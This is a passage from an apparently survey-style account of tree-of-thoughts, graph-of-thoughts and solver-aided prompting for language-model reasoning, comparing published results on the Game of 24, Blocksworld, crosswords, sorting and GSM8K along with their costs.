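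Solving a fifth of small crosswords is also a modest result in absolute terms. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated crossword programs do far better, but they wanted to see how far a general-purpose model could get by proposing and judging its own words.

### When a tree beats a chain

On ordinary question sets, the tree gained little over chains. Yao and colleagues tested a simple version on 100 questions each from GSM8K and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts. GPT-4 wrote five strategies, voted for one, wrote five solutions and voted again. On GSM8K, direct answers scored 51%, chains 86% and the tree 90%. On StrategyQA, the same methods scored 73%, 82% and 83%. With 100 questions per set, the tree's leads over chains of four answers and one answer could easily be chance.

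Kang and colleagues tried to explain which problems benefit from tree search. In a chain of thought, the model needs a rule, learned in training or from examples, for choosing each step. Tree search mostly avoids this need because it can make up for poor choices by trying more steps. It does require knowing which steps are legal, what they lead to and whether the goal has been reached. If the rule for choosing the next step is simple, tree search offers no advantage.

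They examined 50 GSM8K problems and found that 49 could be solved by repeatedly using any equation with only one unknown left. Nobody knows a similar rule for the Game of 24 that would compress the table of best opening moves, which has 13⁴, or 28,561, entries if the four numbers each run from 1 to 13. Kang and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on 1,200 solved games, and it failed every test game, whether it answered directly or wrote out its steps.

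With GPT-4, the tree solved 58% of the same hard games that Yao's group had used, compared with 6% for a chain and 11% for self-consistency. Yao's group had reported 74% for the tree, and the difference may be due to a newer version of GPT-4 or to details of the set-up. When Kang and colleagues split each move into choosing two numbers and then choosing an operation, the tree's score rose to 86%. But the split version depended heavily on its prompt, and its score fell to 23% with three worked examples instead of five.

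On GSM8K they gave the tree and self-consistency the same number of tokens, and self-consistency scored higher. Few studies of the tree make this comparison, though it is the one that matters to anyone paying for the tokens. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) reports a similar result for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. Self-consistency over 32 chains scored 87.3%, while a tree of thoughts scored 83.0% at about twice the cost.

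The equal-budget comparison covers only grade-school arithmetic. For the Game of 24, the closest comparison is Yao's cost table, in which 100 chains used slightly more tokens than the tree but solved 49% of the games, while the tree solved 74%. The two results fit Kang's explanation that voting corrects random errors when each step is easy to choose, but the chains keep making the same mistake when the choice is hard.

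#### A tree with bad proposals

Searching more widely doesn't help if the model proposes illegal steps. Kang and colleagues tested this on Blocksworld problems grouped by plan length. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 53.3 | 35.7 | 40.1 |
| Chain | 58.9 | 36.7 | 42.0 |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 66.2 | 36.9 | 45.4 |
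| Tree | 51.1 | 26.2 | 11.7 |
| Tree that states why each move is legal | 93.3 | 72.6 | 49.3 |

Plain tree of thoughts did worse than a direct answer at every length. It relied on GPT-4 to list the possible moves, and many of them broke the rules. The improved version made GPT-4 write down a move's preconditions before proposing it. For example, before proposing to put one block on another, GPT-4 had to write that it was holding the first and that nothing was on the second. Almost all of its proposals were then legal.

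In an earlier version of this experiment, Shibo Hao's group gave the model a correct list of legal moves. Kang and colleagues removed that list, which is why their plain tree performs so much worse. Anyone comparing published scores for these methods has to check how much of the problem the surrounding program solves.

### Whether a model can judge its own answers

Critics of tree of thoughts have focused on its dependence on the model's judgement. Computers can easily check answers to NP-complete problems, but Stechly and colleagues argued in *On the Self-Verification Limitations* that checking is not necessarily easy for a language model. They tested GPT-4 on three kinds of problem whose answers a program can check.

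GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If it found a fault, GPT-4 received the criticism and the whole history of earlier attempts, then tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a second arrangement, a conventional program checked the answer and reported only whether it was right. In a third, GPT-4 got only the original question each time, with no history or criticism, until an answer passed the program's check or GPT-4 had made 25 attempts. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

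| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks | Fresh attempts, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Self-checking lowered the score on every task except ordinary Blocksworld. On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing connections that weren't in the graph, and then replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

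GPT-4 judged answers much more accurately on the Game of 24, where it was right 87% of the time, but it still accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 21% of correct ones. If the same rates held for 100 first attempts, of which 5 were right, GPT-4 would accept 4 of the correct answers and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones. Fewer than a third of the answers it accepted would be correct. Even a checker with high overall accuracy can accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare, as they are on problems that call for a search.

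Stechly and colleagues concluded that detailed criticism adds little and that most of the improvement comes from many guesses and a reliable checker. Their figures support this for the Game of 24 and graph colouring but not for Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 scored 87% when told the first error in its plan, 60% when told only that the plan was wrong, and 68% with 15 fresh attempts.

It is debatable how much of this applies to a tree, because those tests covered verdicts on complete answers and a tree scores partial ones. Partial solutions are in one way harder to judge. To check a finished equation, the model only has to do the arithmetic, but to decide whether 6, 9 and 10 can still make 24, it has to search. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) describes a scoring error in which a model gave 6, 9 and 10 the top score, although no combination of them makes 24. In another game it scored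 the options sensibly, with 0.7 for 4, 4 and 5 (4 × 5 + 4 = 24) and 0.1 for 5, 10 and 10, which cannot make 24.

Yao and colleagues reply that scores only need to be good enough to help. The Game of 24 results support this, since a breadth of 5 leaves room for some wrong labels, and switching to the weaker GPT-3.5 for scoring lowered the success rate by only ten points. The crossword results are less encouraging, because a single wrong "impossible" label can keep the search from finding the solution.

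#### How accurate the scores have to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of using a scoring model: writing five complete answers and taking the highest-scoring one, revising an answer repeatedly in response to the scores, and tree search. The tasks were translating questions into database queries and solving GSM8K problems by writing short programs. CodeLlama 13B, a small open model, wrote all the answers.

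To vary the accuracy of the scores, the researchers started with scores based on the correct answers and randomly flipped a chosen fraction of them. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, its performance jumped and it began to overtake them.

The scorer must be very accurate because its errors compound over the steps of a search. Suppose a search keeps one partial solution at a time, and at each step the scorer has a 90% chance of keeping it on a path to the answer. The search is still on track roughly 73% of the time after three steps and 35% after ten. With an 80% chance, the figures are 51% and 11%. Keeping more partial solutions allows the scorer to be less accurate, but requires more calls to the model.

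Real models mostly fell short of 90% accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Shown one correct and one incorrect database query, GPT-4 Turbo gave the correct one the higher score about 76% of the time. It reached 93.8% on GSM8K, but the full tree experiments used the cheaper GPT-3.5, which reached 72.1%. In those experiments, tree search solved 50% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 47% for picking the best of five complete answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. On one set of database questions with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, it took about 405 seconds per question, while picking from complete answers took 24.

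Running the queries and feeding the results to the scorer helped all three methods, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy on database queries to about 90%, but tree search still had no clear lead. Chen and colleagues examined cases where the simplest method succeeded and tree search failed. At least half of these failures came from the scorer rating a wrong program above a correct one. Once a bad partial program had a high score, the search rarely explored alternatives.

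These tasks aren't constraint puzzles, so the 90% threshold probably doesn't carry over exactly. Kang's explanation suggests that trees are unlikely to help much on GSM8K, because the next step is usually easy to choose. The finding that a search guided by bad scores can be worse than no search is more general.

### Having the model write the search instead

A more basic objection is that the model shouldn't be doing the search at all. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) judged these methods by two standard properties of search algorithms: soundness, meaning that every solution returned is correct, and completeness, meaning that the algorithm always finds a solution when one exists. Tree of thoughts guarantees neither. The model may propose an illegal step or accept a wrong answer, which breaks soundness, and it may never propose the one step that works, which breaks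 completeness. In Kang's Game of 24 experiments, missing moves were the most common error in GPT-4's tree.

The other complaint is the number of calls to the model. In a breadth-five search of the Game of 24, the model generates proposals 11 times per game, once at the start and five times at each of the two later steps. If each reply contains eight proposals, the model must score 88 partial solutions three times each. The total is 275 replies for one game and 27,500 for all 100 games.

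But the game has only 3,888 possible sequences of moves. There are six ways to pick two numbers from four and six ways to combine each pair, because order matters for subtraction and division. That gives 36 first moves, followed by 18 second moves and 6 final ones. A short program can try every sequence almost instantly and will solve every game that has a solution.

Katz and colleagues therefore asked the model to write the parts of that program that define the search. An ordinary search algorithm then used this code on every problem. This solved the entire test sets for four kinds of search problem from the earlier literature, with only a few calls to the model for each kind. A person had helped the model get the code right, and in the follow-up, *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the need for that help.

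This argument is strong for puzzles whose rules fit in a few lines of code, such as Sudoku, graph colouring, Blocksworld and the Game of 24. It is weaker for problems whose rules are easy to understand but hard to program. In a crossword, no short piece of code can check whether a word fits the clue "to heap", so the knowledge has to come from a model or a large dictionary of clues. Yao and colleagues similarly present their method as a way to search through problems that are hard to state formally, and they include a writing task for this reason. GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence unrelated to the others. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of passages, human judges preferred the tree-of-thoughts version in 41 and the chain-of-thought version in 21.

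In crosswords and similar problems, the program can enforce exact rules, such as matching letters, and leave the model to interpret the clues. Yao's crossword search already partly does this.

### Tree of thoughts as heuristic search

Planning researchers had been studying search through trees of partial solutions for decades before language models came along. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, translates the newer methods into the older vocabulary and asks what gets lost. In classical search, each partial solution $n$ has a priority

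$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting there and $h(n)$ estimates the remaining cost. The well-known A* algorithm always expands the partial solution with the lowest $f$. If $h$ never overestimates the remaining cost, A* is guaranteed to find the cheapest solution.

A language model's score, such as "sure" or "8 out of 10", estimates the chance of success, not how many steps remain. Sharon notes that a probability $p$ can be turned into a cost by taking $-\log p$, but this doesn't supply the guarantee, since the model can still overestimate. Sharon surveyed a dozen applications, including Yao's three, and found none that calculated $h$ from an explicit model of the problem. Every one that used such an estimate got it from a trained model. Programs were used mostly to check legality or test finished solutions.

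The way next steps are generated is also unreliable. A classical program lists all the legal moves, but a language model generates only a few and may generate different ones if prompted again, so most proofs that a search will eventually find the answer don't apply. Widening the search doesn't help if the model never generates the needed move.

Tree search can also repeat work. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can reach 4 and 6 by subtracting 9 from 13 and then 4 from 10, by making those two moves in the opposite order, or by adding 9 and 10 and subtracting 13. Tree search treats these as three separate partial solutions and may score each one. In the Game of 24, a program could find the duplicates by comparing the remaining numbers. Sharon regards recognising duplicates in general as an open problem, because two different passages of text can describe the same position. Graph of thoughts,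 a later scheme, lets branches merge.

#### Other ways to search the tree

Many later methods keep the tree but change the search order. Monte Carlo tree search, which Chen's group used, is a popular choice. The program picks a promising partial solution, adds a step and has the model finish the solution quickly several times. It scores the finished attempts and passes the best score back up the tree, so the scores of early steps reflect how the attempts turned out. This avoids judging partial solutions but requires generating many more tokens.

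Pendurkar and Sharon's method, described in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026), limits the number of calls to the model. It does without separate scores and uses the probabilities that the model already assigns to its own thoughts. If $d(n)$ is the number of thoughts in a partial solution and $\pi(n)$ the product of their probabilities, the program expands the one with the smallest

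$$\frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)}.$$

A sequence of two thoughts with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 scores 2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 10. This beats a single thought with probability 0.05, which scores 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, because lower scores are better. The method works well if the model tends to assign high probabilities to good moves. That is doubtful in the Game of 24, where GPT-4's chains often started badly. Pendurkar and Sharon left the game out of their main tests because the small model they tried, Llama 3.2 1B, produced invalid moves more than 40% of the time.

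*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) cites applications of tree search beyond puzzles, including hardware design code, machine translation and conversational recommendation.

#### The tree and reasoning models

A model can also write out the search without an outside program, as GPT-4 did in Sel and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments. Kang and colleagues tried both approaches on the task of finding a route between two cities using direct flights. In one version, a program ran a breadth-first search and asked the model only which cities had direct flights from a given city. In another, the model wrote the entire search, including the list of cities still to visit.

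With three worked examples and mid-sized cities, GPT-3.5 found a valid route 51.6% of the time with an ordinary chain of thought, 75.4% when the program ran the search and 77.0% when the model wrote out the search itself. GPT-4 scored 68.0%, 78.7% and 69.7%, so writing out the search helped it little. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 47.5% when it wrote out the search and 64.8% with an ordinary chain. These models could imitate a search when shown one, but not reliably.

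Reasoning models learn in training to try a line of thought, drop it and return to an earlier point, which is much of what the program controlling the tree did. The experiments by Yao, Kang, Stechly and Chen predate these models or used models without that training, so the gains they found may not carry over. An external tree search might still help a reasoning model that overlooks the right first move, and a reliable checking program should help any model that accepts its own wrong answers. A test of whether the tree itself helps would have to give the reasoning model the same total number of tokens in a single chain, as Kang's group did for self-consistency on GSM8K. Otherwise a gain could come entirely from the extra computation.

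## Graph of thoughts: splitting a problem and merging the parts

In a tree search, each partial solution grows out of exactly one earlier one, so the program can't combine the good parts of two branches. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction. A person decides how to break up a problem, the model solves the parts, and further prompts merge the results. GPT-3.5 sorted long lists of numbers more accurately this way than with a tree, and at lower cost. But none of the tasks in the paper, including sorting, is a constraint problem.

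### Thoughts, arrows and a fixed plan

Each thought is a point in a graph. An arrow runs from one thought to another if the model received the first as input when it wrote the second. A thought can have several incoming arrows, whereas in a chain or a tree it has at most one.

The program extends the graph with three operations. Generating means writing one or more new thoughts from an existing one, as in a tree. Aggregating means merging several thoughts into a new one, with an arrow from each to the new one. Refining means rewriting a thought to improve it, which Besta and colleagues draw as an arrow from the thought back to itself.

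As in a tree search, the program scores thoughts and keeps the best few. The score can come from the model, a person or a few lines of code.

In graph of thoughts, the user decides how to split the problem and writes out the whole sequence of operations before the run starts. The sequence then stays fixed while the model fills in the thoughts. In *Framework of Thoughts*, Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) compared 15 prompting schemes by how much of the structure the user has to supply, and classed only graph of thoughts as fully manual.

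### Sorting by merging

The main example is sorting a list of digits from 0 to 9, with repeats. The models Besta and colleagues tried could not reliably sort lists beyond a certain length, because they lost or added copies of a digit.

To sort the list 3, 1, 3, 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, a solver can split it in the middle and sort each half, which gives 0, 1, 3, 3 and 0, 1, 2, 3. It then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front digits, which gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. Fricke and colleagues' version splits a list of 128 digits into eight short lists, has the model sort each one several times and keeps the best attempt for each. The model then merges neighbouring lists in pairs until one is left, and tries to repair any mistakes in it.

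If $a$ is the input list and $b$ the output, the error score is

$$\#\{i : b_i>b_{i+1}\}+\sum_{v=0}^{9}\bigl|\#\{j:b_j=v\}-\#\{j:a_j=v\}\bigr|.$$

The first term counts neighbouring digits in the wrong order, and the second counts missing or surplus copies. The output 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 is missing a 3, so it would score one error. A short program can calculate this without the correct answer, so choosing which attempts to keep in the graph doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which was the weak point of the tree.

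### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also compared the schemes theoretically, by latency and volume. Latency is the number of arrows from the starting thought to the final one. Volume is the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced the final one, meaning those connected to it by a path of arrows leading forward. They assume that every thought takes the same time to write and that every scheme gets the same total number of thoughts, $N$. The branching factor is $k$.

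| Scheme | Latency | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | $N$ | $N$ |
| Self-consistency ($k$ chains) | $N/k$ | $N/k$ |
| Tree | $\log_k N$ | $O(\log_k N)$ |
| Graph | $\log_k N$ | $N$ |

The graph is a tree that branches out, followed by its mirror image, which merges the branches again. Suppose the budget is 22 thoughts. A single chain takes 21 steps, and all 21 earlier thoughts can influence the last. Three chains of seven thoughts from a shared start take seven steps each, but each answer draws on only seven earlier thoughts. In a tree that branches in two at each step, an answer is at most four steps from the start and draws on at most four thoughts. A graph that widens from one thought to two, four and eight, then narrows to four, two and one, takes six steps, and its final thought draws on all 21 others.

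Low latency saves time only if the program sends independent prompts in parallel. Fricke and colleagues found that, for lists of 128 digits, the graph took 259 seconds per list with prompts run one after another and 30 seconds with prompts run in parallel. The tree took 452 and 39 seconds, respectively.

Volume is a weaker guide to quality because it counts every thought that could have affected the answer, even if nothing useful from that thought survived the merging. Sorting loses nothing in the merging, because each sorted part contains everything needed for the next merge. A single chain has as much volume as the graph, but single chains did poorly on long lists.

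### Results on the four tasks

Besta and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 inputs each for sorting, set intersection and keyword counting, and on 50 for document merging. They tuned the shape of the tree and tested two versions, one wide and shallow and the other narrower and deeper.

When sorting 128 digits, the graph had a median error about 62% lower than the wide tree's and cost more than 31% less. Compared with the deeper tree, which cost about as much as the graph, the graph's median error was negligibly lower at 32 digits, 61% lower at 64 digits and 69% lower at 128.

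In the set intersection task, the model had to find the elements shared by two sets of up to 128 items. The graph split one set into pieces, compared each piece with the whole other set and joined the results. In keyword counting, it split a text into passages, counted the country names in each and added up the counts. In document merging, the model combined overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one, then rated the result from 0 to 10 for lack of repetition and for completeness. The graph beat both trees on all these tasks.

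Every prompt repeats the worked examples, so splitting a text into more passages can increase the total number of tokens processed unless the examples are shortened too. Besta and colleagues recommend splitting until the model usually gets each piece right with a single prompt.

Single chains were much cheaper than the graph but made many more mistakes. At 64 digits, the graph's median error was about 65% lower. Besta and colleagues left their self-consistency results out of the paper, so their figures don't show whether many chains would match the graph for the same money. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, point out that a chain takes one call to the model per problem, while a graph or a tree takes a number of calls proportional to its number of thoughts.

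Fricke and colleagues repeated the 128-digit test with GPT-3.5 on 50 lists. The graph averaged 12.7 mistakes at 5.0 cents per list, and the tree averaged 18.4 mistakes at 15.9 cents. The graph made about 31% fewer mistakes, a smaller advantage than in the original experiment, though this figure compares means and the original compares medians. Its cost advantage was larger. In this version the tree drafts the whole sorted list at once and then revises it, so much of the difference probably comes from the graph working on short lists.

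### When conditions cross the split

Besta and colleagues suggest that the scheme works because merging partial results is usually easier than solving the whole problem at once. Sorting is an ideal case because each short list has only one correct order and any two sorted lists can be merged. The pieces of a set or a text are nearly as independent as these lists.

Constraint problems often can't be split into independent parts like this. Suppose two university departments are planning afternoon talks and share two speakers, Xu and Yara. Each will speak at 1, 2 or 3 o'clock, which gives nine combinations of times. The biology talks fit only if Xu speaks before Yara, which leaves three combinations: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The physics talks fit only if Xu doesn't speak at 1 and the two speak at different times, which leaves four. The only combination on both lists is Xu at 2 and Yara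 at 3.

If the model solves each half correctly but returns only one timetable for each, picked at random from those combinations, the halves agree on average once in twelve attempts. To make the merge reliable, the model has to list every combination of the shared values that each half can accept, which here means solving up to nine small problems per half.

Merging parts that share $s$ unknowns, each with $d$ possible values, means reconciling up to $d^s$ combinations. Five shared unknowns with three values each give up to 243 combinations, and ten give up to 59,049.

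Splitting can still help when the parts share few unknowns. A problem with 20 yes/no unknowns has 1,048,576 combinations. If it splits into two halves that share only two unknowns, each half has 11 unknowns and 2,048 combinations, so a solver can try everything in both halves with 4,096 checks. It then only needs to compare the values each half allows for the shared pair.

The guest list splits badly because, with Ann and Bob in one part and Cy and Dee in the other, three of the four conditions involve guests from both parts. The first part allows three choices (nobody, Bob alone, or both) and the second allows all four, which leaves 12 combinations to check in the merge, compared with 16 for the undivided problem. Cutting a Sudoku below its third row keeps every box whole but splits all nine columns.

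A user who fixes the plan in advance also has to know where to divide the problem. The same plan suits every list of 128 digits, but the best place to divide a logic grid depends on its clues.

### Tests on puzzles

Later researchers ran versions of graph of thoughts on the Game of 24, crosswords and two movement puzzles, usually to compare with their own schemes. The table shows the share of problems solved with GPT-4 or, for crosswords, the share of correct letters. *Fleet of Agents* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports the total cost of each test, and *Everything of Thoughts* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the average number of model calls per problem.

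| Test | One chain | Self-consistency | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, Potamitis and colleagues | 6.0% (\$7) | 10.0% (\$49) | 74.0% (\$75) | 63.0% (\$70) |
| Crossword letters, Potamitis and colleagues | 39.4% (\$1) | 39.4% (\$3) | 39.7% (\$49) | 41.2% (\$30) |
| Game of 24, Ding and colleagues | 4.4% (1 call) | 4.4% (10 calls) | 60.6% (40 calls) | 10.9% (7 calls) |
| Sliding tiles, Ding and colleagues | 7.6% (1 call) | 8.4% (10 calls) | 13.4% (54 calls) | 3.4% (19 calls) |
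| 2 × 2 Rubik's cube, Ding and colleagues | 1.1% (1 call) | 1.1% (10 calls) | 19.6% (57 calls) | 18.0% (9 calls) |

The top row gives the fairest comparison, since the tree and the graph cost nearly the same there, and the tree solved 11 more games out of 100. On crosswords, the graph got about seven more letters out of 500 right than the tree, and both barely beat a chain that cost a small fraction as much. Yao's group had reported that the tree got 78% of letters right on puzzles of this kind, so the two set-ups must have differed in some important way.

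The two graph scores on the Game of 24, 63.0% and 10.9%, are far apart because graph of thoughts leaves so much up to the implementer. Ding and colleagues' version kept only the best thought at each step, so it had almost nothing to merge. On the cube, however, it nearly matched tree of thoughts with about a sixth of the calls.

Ding and colleagues' scheme moves most of the search out of the language model. They trained a small network on other games to guide a search program, and GPT-4 only looked for mistakes in the moves the program proposed. This solved 85.4% of the Game of 24 problems with fewer than two GPT-4 calls each. Without GPT-4, the search program and network solved 62.8%.

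Another scheme is called Graph of Thought, in the singular, and people sometimes credit it with the results of Besta's Graph of Thoughts, or the reverse. According to the survey *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024), the Graph of Thought program builds the graph recursively, starting from the question, while Besta's follows a plan the user has written. *Boosting Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models through a New Framework* (2023) reports that Graph of Thought solved 97% of Game of 24 problems in its strongest setting.

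A graph could also reduce the waste that Sharon identified in tree search by recognising when two branches have reached the same position. Besta's aggregation doesn't do this, since it writes a new thought from several old ones. Fricke and colleagues came closer by storing the model's replies and reusing them for identical prompts. In a tree search on the Game of 24 with GPT-4o, reusing replies within each game cut the cost from 29.6 to 25.1 cents, and reusing them across games as well cut it to 16.1 cents. This method misses repeated work when the prompts differ in wording, so the true amount of repetition is probably larger.

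#### Letting the model choose the structure

In *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts*, Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues (2025) had the model build the graph for each question. The model writes up to three thoughts per layer for up to three layers and decides which earlier thoughts each new one depends on. If it judges a thought too complex to answer directly, it builds a smaller graph for that thought.

With GPT-4o mini, this approach solved 10 of the 20 hardest Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 4 for a chain of thought and 2 for direct answers. The sample is tiny, and the graph can take dozens of calls while the chain takes one. Pandey and colleagues did not run a tree search themselves.

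On crosswords, the adaptive graph got 11.1% of words right, compared with 3.0% for a chain of thought. But an earlier method from the same group got 11.0% without a graph, by having the model keep questioning and extending its own answer. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that any method that keeps the model working long enough might do as well.

Revising earlier entries may matter more on crosswords than merging. In *THOUGHTSCULPT* (Chi, Yang and Klein, 2024), the program could replace words already in the grid as well as add new ones, and it beat a tree that could only add words when each method had only 20 steps. Even Self-Refine, a loop in which GPT-4 criticises and rewrites its own grid, got 46.5% of words right, compared with 15.6% for chain-of-thought prompting. Graph of thoughts already includes this refining operation, but refining doesn't require a graph.

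#### Merging several chains

Yang, Lian and Li (2025), in *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models*, start from complete chains. The model writes several solutions by different approaches, checks them against one another and merges steps that the chains have in common. It then estimates the chance $W$ that each step is right. If a step can follow from any of several earlier steps with success chances $P_1,\dots,P_n$, its own chance is

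$$P=W\left[1-\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-P_j)\right].$$

If two chains reach a step with $W=0.9$, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the step gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.72. The formula treats the chains as independent. GPT-4's chains on the Game of 24 kept failing on the same games, so the formula can give too much weight to agreement between chains.

For the Game of 24, Yang and colleagues searched forward from the given numbers and backward from 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a backward step could use 4 × 6 = 24, so the other three numbers must make 6. The forward search meets it by computing 13 − 9 = 4 and then 10 − 4 = 6. This kind of merge is easy because a program can check whether the two positions match. The method solved all 95 test games, averaging 7.3 calls per game.

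Their comparison with other schemes is less reliable. They state that every method ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, but the 74.0% they list for tree of thoughts and the 85.4% for Ding's method are the figures those methods' inventors reported for GPT-4. They list graph of thoughts at 5.3%.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes small ordering puzzles with many other tasks. Their method scored 86.2%, compared with 78.3% for a chain and 83.4% for self-consistency over five chains. Removing the graph-building stage lowered the score by only 1.5 points, so most of the gain seems to come from sampling and checking several solutions. No published test seems to compare a graph scheme with a tree or a chain on full logic grids using the same budget.

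## Letting the model write the constraints and a solver do the search

Graph of thoughts still leaves the model to solve every part of a problem. In another approach, the model only translates the problem into formal constraints, and a general-purpose solver such as Z3 finds values that satisfy them. The model writes no search code, whereas in *Thought of Search* it wrote search code for each kind of puzzle.

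This approach is attractive because translating a problem into constraints takes about as much text as the problem itself, while the number of combinations to search grows exponentially. Models from 2022 to 2024 did much better on constraint problems with a solver, but newer reasoning models often do worse with one.

### The guest list as four clauses

In a notation close to the one Z3 accepts, the host's four conditions become:

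```
Implies(Ann, Bob)
Implies(Bob, Cy)
Not(And(Ann, Cy))
Or(Ann, Dee)
```

Each line translates one sentence, and the lines can come in any order. The model doesn't have to identify Ann as the person to settle first.

Z3 finds that the conditions are satisfiable and returns one set of values, for example Dee true and the other three false. To get the other valid lists, the host adds a clause that excludes that list and runs the solver again. Once the third list is also excluded, the solver finds the conditions unsatisfiable, so there are no more valid lists.

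The solver can also determine what must be true of every valid list. To find out whether Dee has to come, the host adds `Not(Dee)`. Condition 4 then requires Ann, but the other three conditions rule her out, so the solver reports that no solution exists. This proves Dee is on every valid list.

### SatLM

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness in step-by-step prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting works well when the wording of a problem already suggests a plan, but less well when the problem only lists conditions. The same is true of program-aided prompting, in which the model writes its steps as a Python program and an interpreter runs them.

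Ye and colleagues divide the work into parsing the problem, planning the solution and executing the plan. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model does all three. In program-aided prompting, the model parses and plans, and an interpreter executes the plan. In SatLM, the model only parses, and the Z3 solver plans and executes.

In one of their worked examples, Jeff buys 6 pairs of shoes and 4 jerseys for \$560, and a jersey costs a quarter as much as a pair of shoes. The program-aided solution divides 560 by 6 + 4 × ¼ to get \$80 a pair, which requires combining the two equations before writing that line. The SatLM version states both equations separately, and Z3 solves for the total cost of the shoes, \$480.

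If $\Phi$ stands for all the conditions, $V$ for the unknowns and $Q$ for the quantity in question, the solver looks for a value $a$ such that

$$\forall V\,(\Phi\Rightarrow Q=a).$$

In words, $Q$ must equal $a$ in every solution.

Ye and colleagues tested the method mainly on Codex, giving it the same worked problems for every kind of prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions it got right when it answered each question once. GSM-Sys is a subset of 547 GSM8K problems whose published solutions appear to use systems of equations.

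| Problems | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Program-aided | SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.2 | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| GSM-Sys | 21.0 | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| Algebra textbook problems | 45.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| LSAT puzzles | 22.0 | 23.5 | – | 35.0 |
| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 41.2 | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| Deduction from stated rules (ProofWriter) | 76.6 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |

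The solver made no difference on GSM8K as a whole, where most problems are serial, but on GSM-Sys it raised accuracy by 26 points over program-aided prompting. Sprague and colleagues found that written steps gave almost no gain on puzzles like those from the LSAT. On the LSAT puzzles here, too, chain of thought scored only 1.5 points higher than direct answers, while SatLM scored 13 points higher. SatLM's 35.0% is still low, since guessing gives 20%.

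The LSAT row has no program-aided score because Ye and colleagues saw no way to express strategies such as proof by contradiction in Python. That reflects how people used program-aided prompting at the time, since Python can also search by brute force. One of the LSAT puzzles in their prompts asks which five of nine treatments a doctor will prescribe, and a short loop could try all 126 combinations.

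Most of the gain came from solving the conditions rather than writing them down. On GSM-Sys, Codex scored 26.6% when it wrote the conditions and then answered at once, 54.5% when it worked through them in a chain of thought, and 69.4% when Z3 solved them. Sprague and colleagues later found the same pattern with newer models.

Ye and colleagues also examined 40 GSM-Sys problems that Z3 solved and the written chain did not. The chain followed a wrong line of reasoning in 72.5% of them and made a calculation error in the rest. On ordinary GSM8K problems, faulty reasoning accounted for only 42.5% of the failures. So the solver helped with the interlocking equations mainly by finding a correct way to solve them, which a calculator could not have done.

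### Errors that show and errors that don't

A solver guarantees that its answer fits the conditions it received, but it can't check whether those conditions match the original problem. The guest list example shows that only some translation mistakes are obvious.

| Mistake in the translation | What the solver returns | How the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled function name | An error message | At once |
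| Condition 4 written as "Ann and Dee" | No solution exists | Only if the host knows that there is one |
| Condition 3 left out | One of five lists, perhaps Ann, Bob and Cy | It doesn't, unless someone checks the list by hand |
| Condition 2 reversed, "if Cy comes, Bob comes" | One of five lists, perhaps Ann and Bob | It doesn't, unless someone checks the list by hand |

In a puzzle with exactly one answer, a missing condition can also show up as a second solution. SatLM therefore gives no answer when the conditions allow several answers, and also when they contradict each other or the code fails. On GSM-Sys it answered 90.0% of questions and got 77.1% of those right. Program-aided prompting, which detects only code failures, answered 95.8% and got 45.2% of those right.

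SatLM still gave a wrong answer, with no warning, to about a fifth of the GSM-Sys questions. In one GSM8K problem, Martin rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big one, for 52 rings altogether. The intended reading is a third plus four, which makes 36 rings of the big bell. Codex multiplied by four instead, so the equations had a single solution, about 22.3 rings of the big bell. The number of rings has to be whole, but Codex hadn't written that as a constraint.

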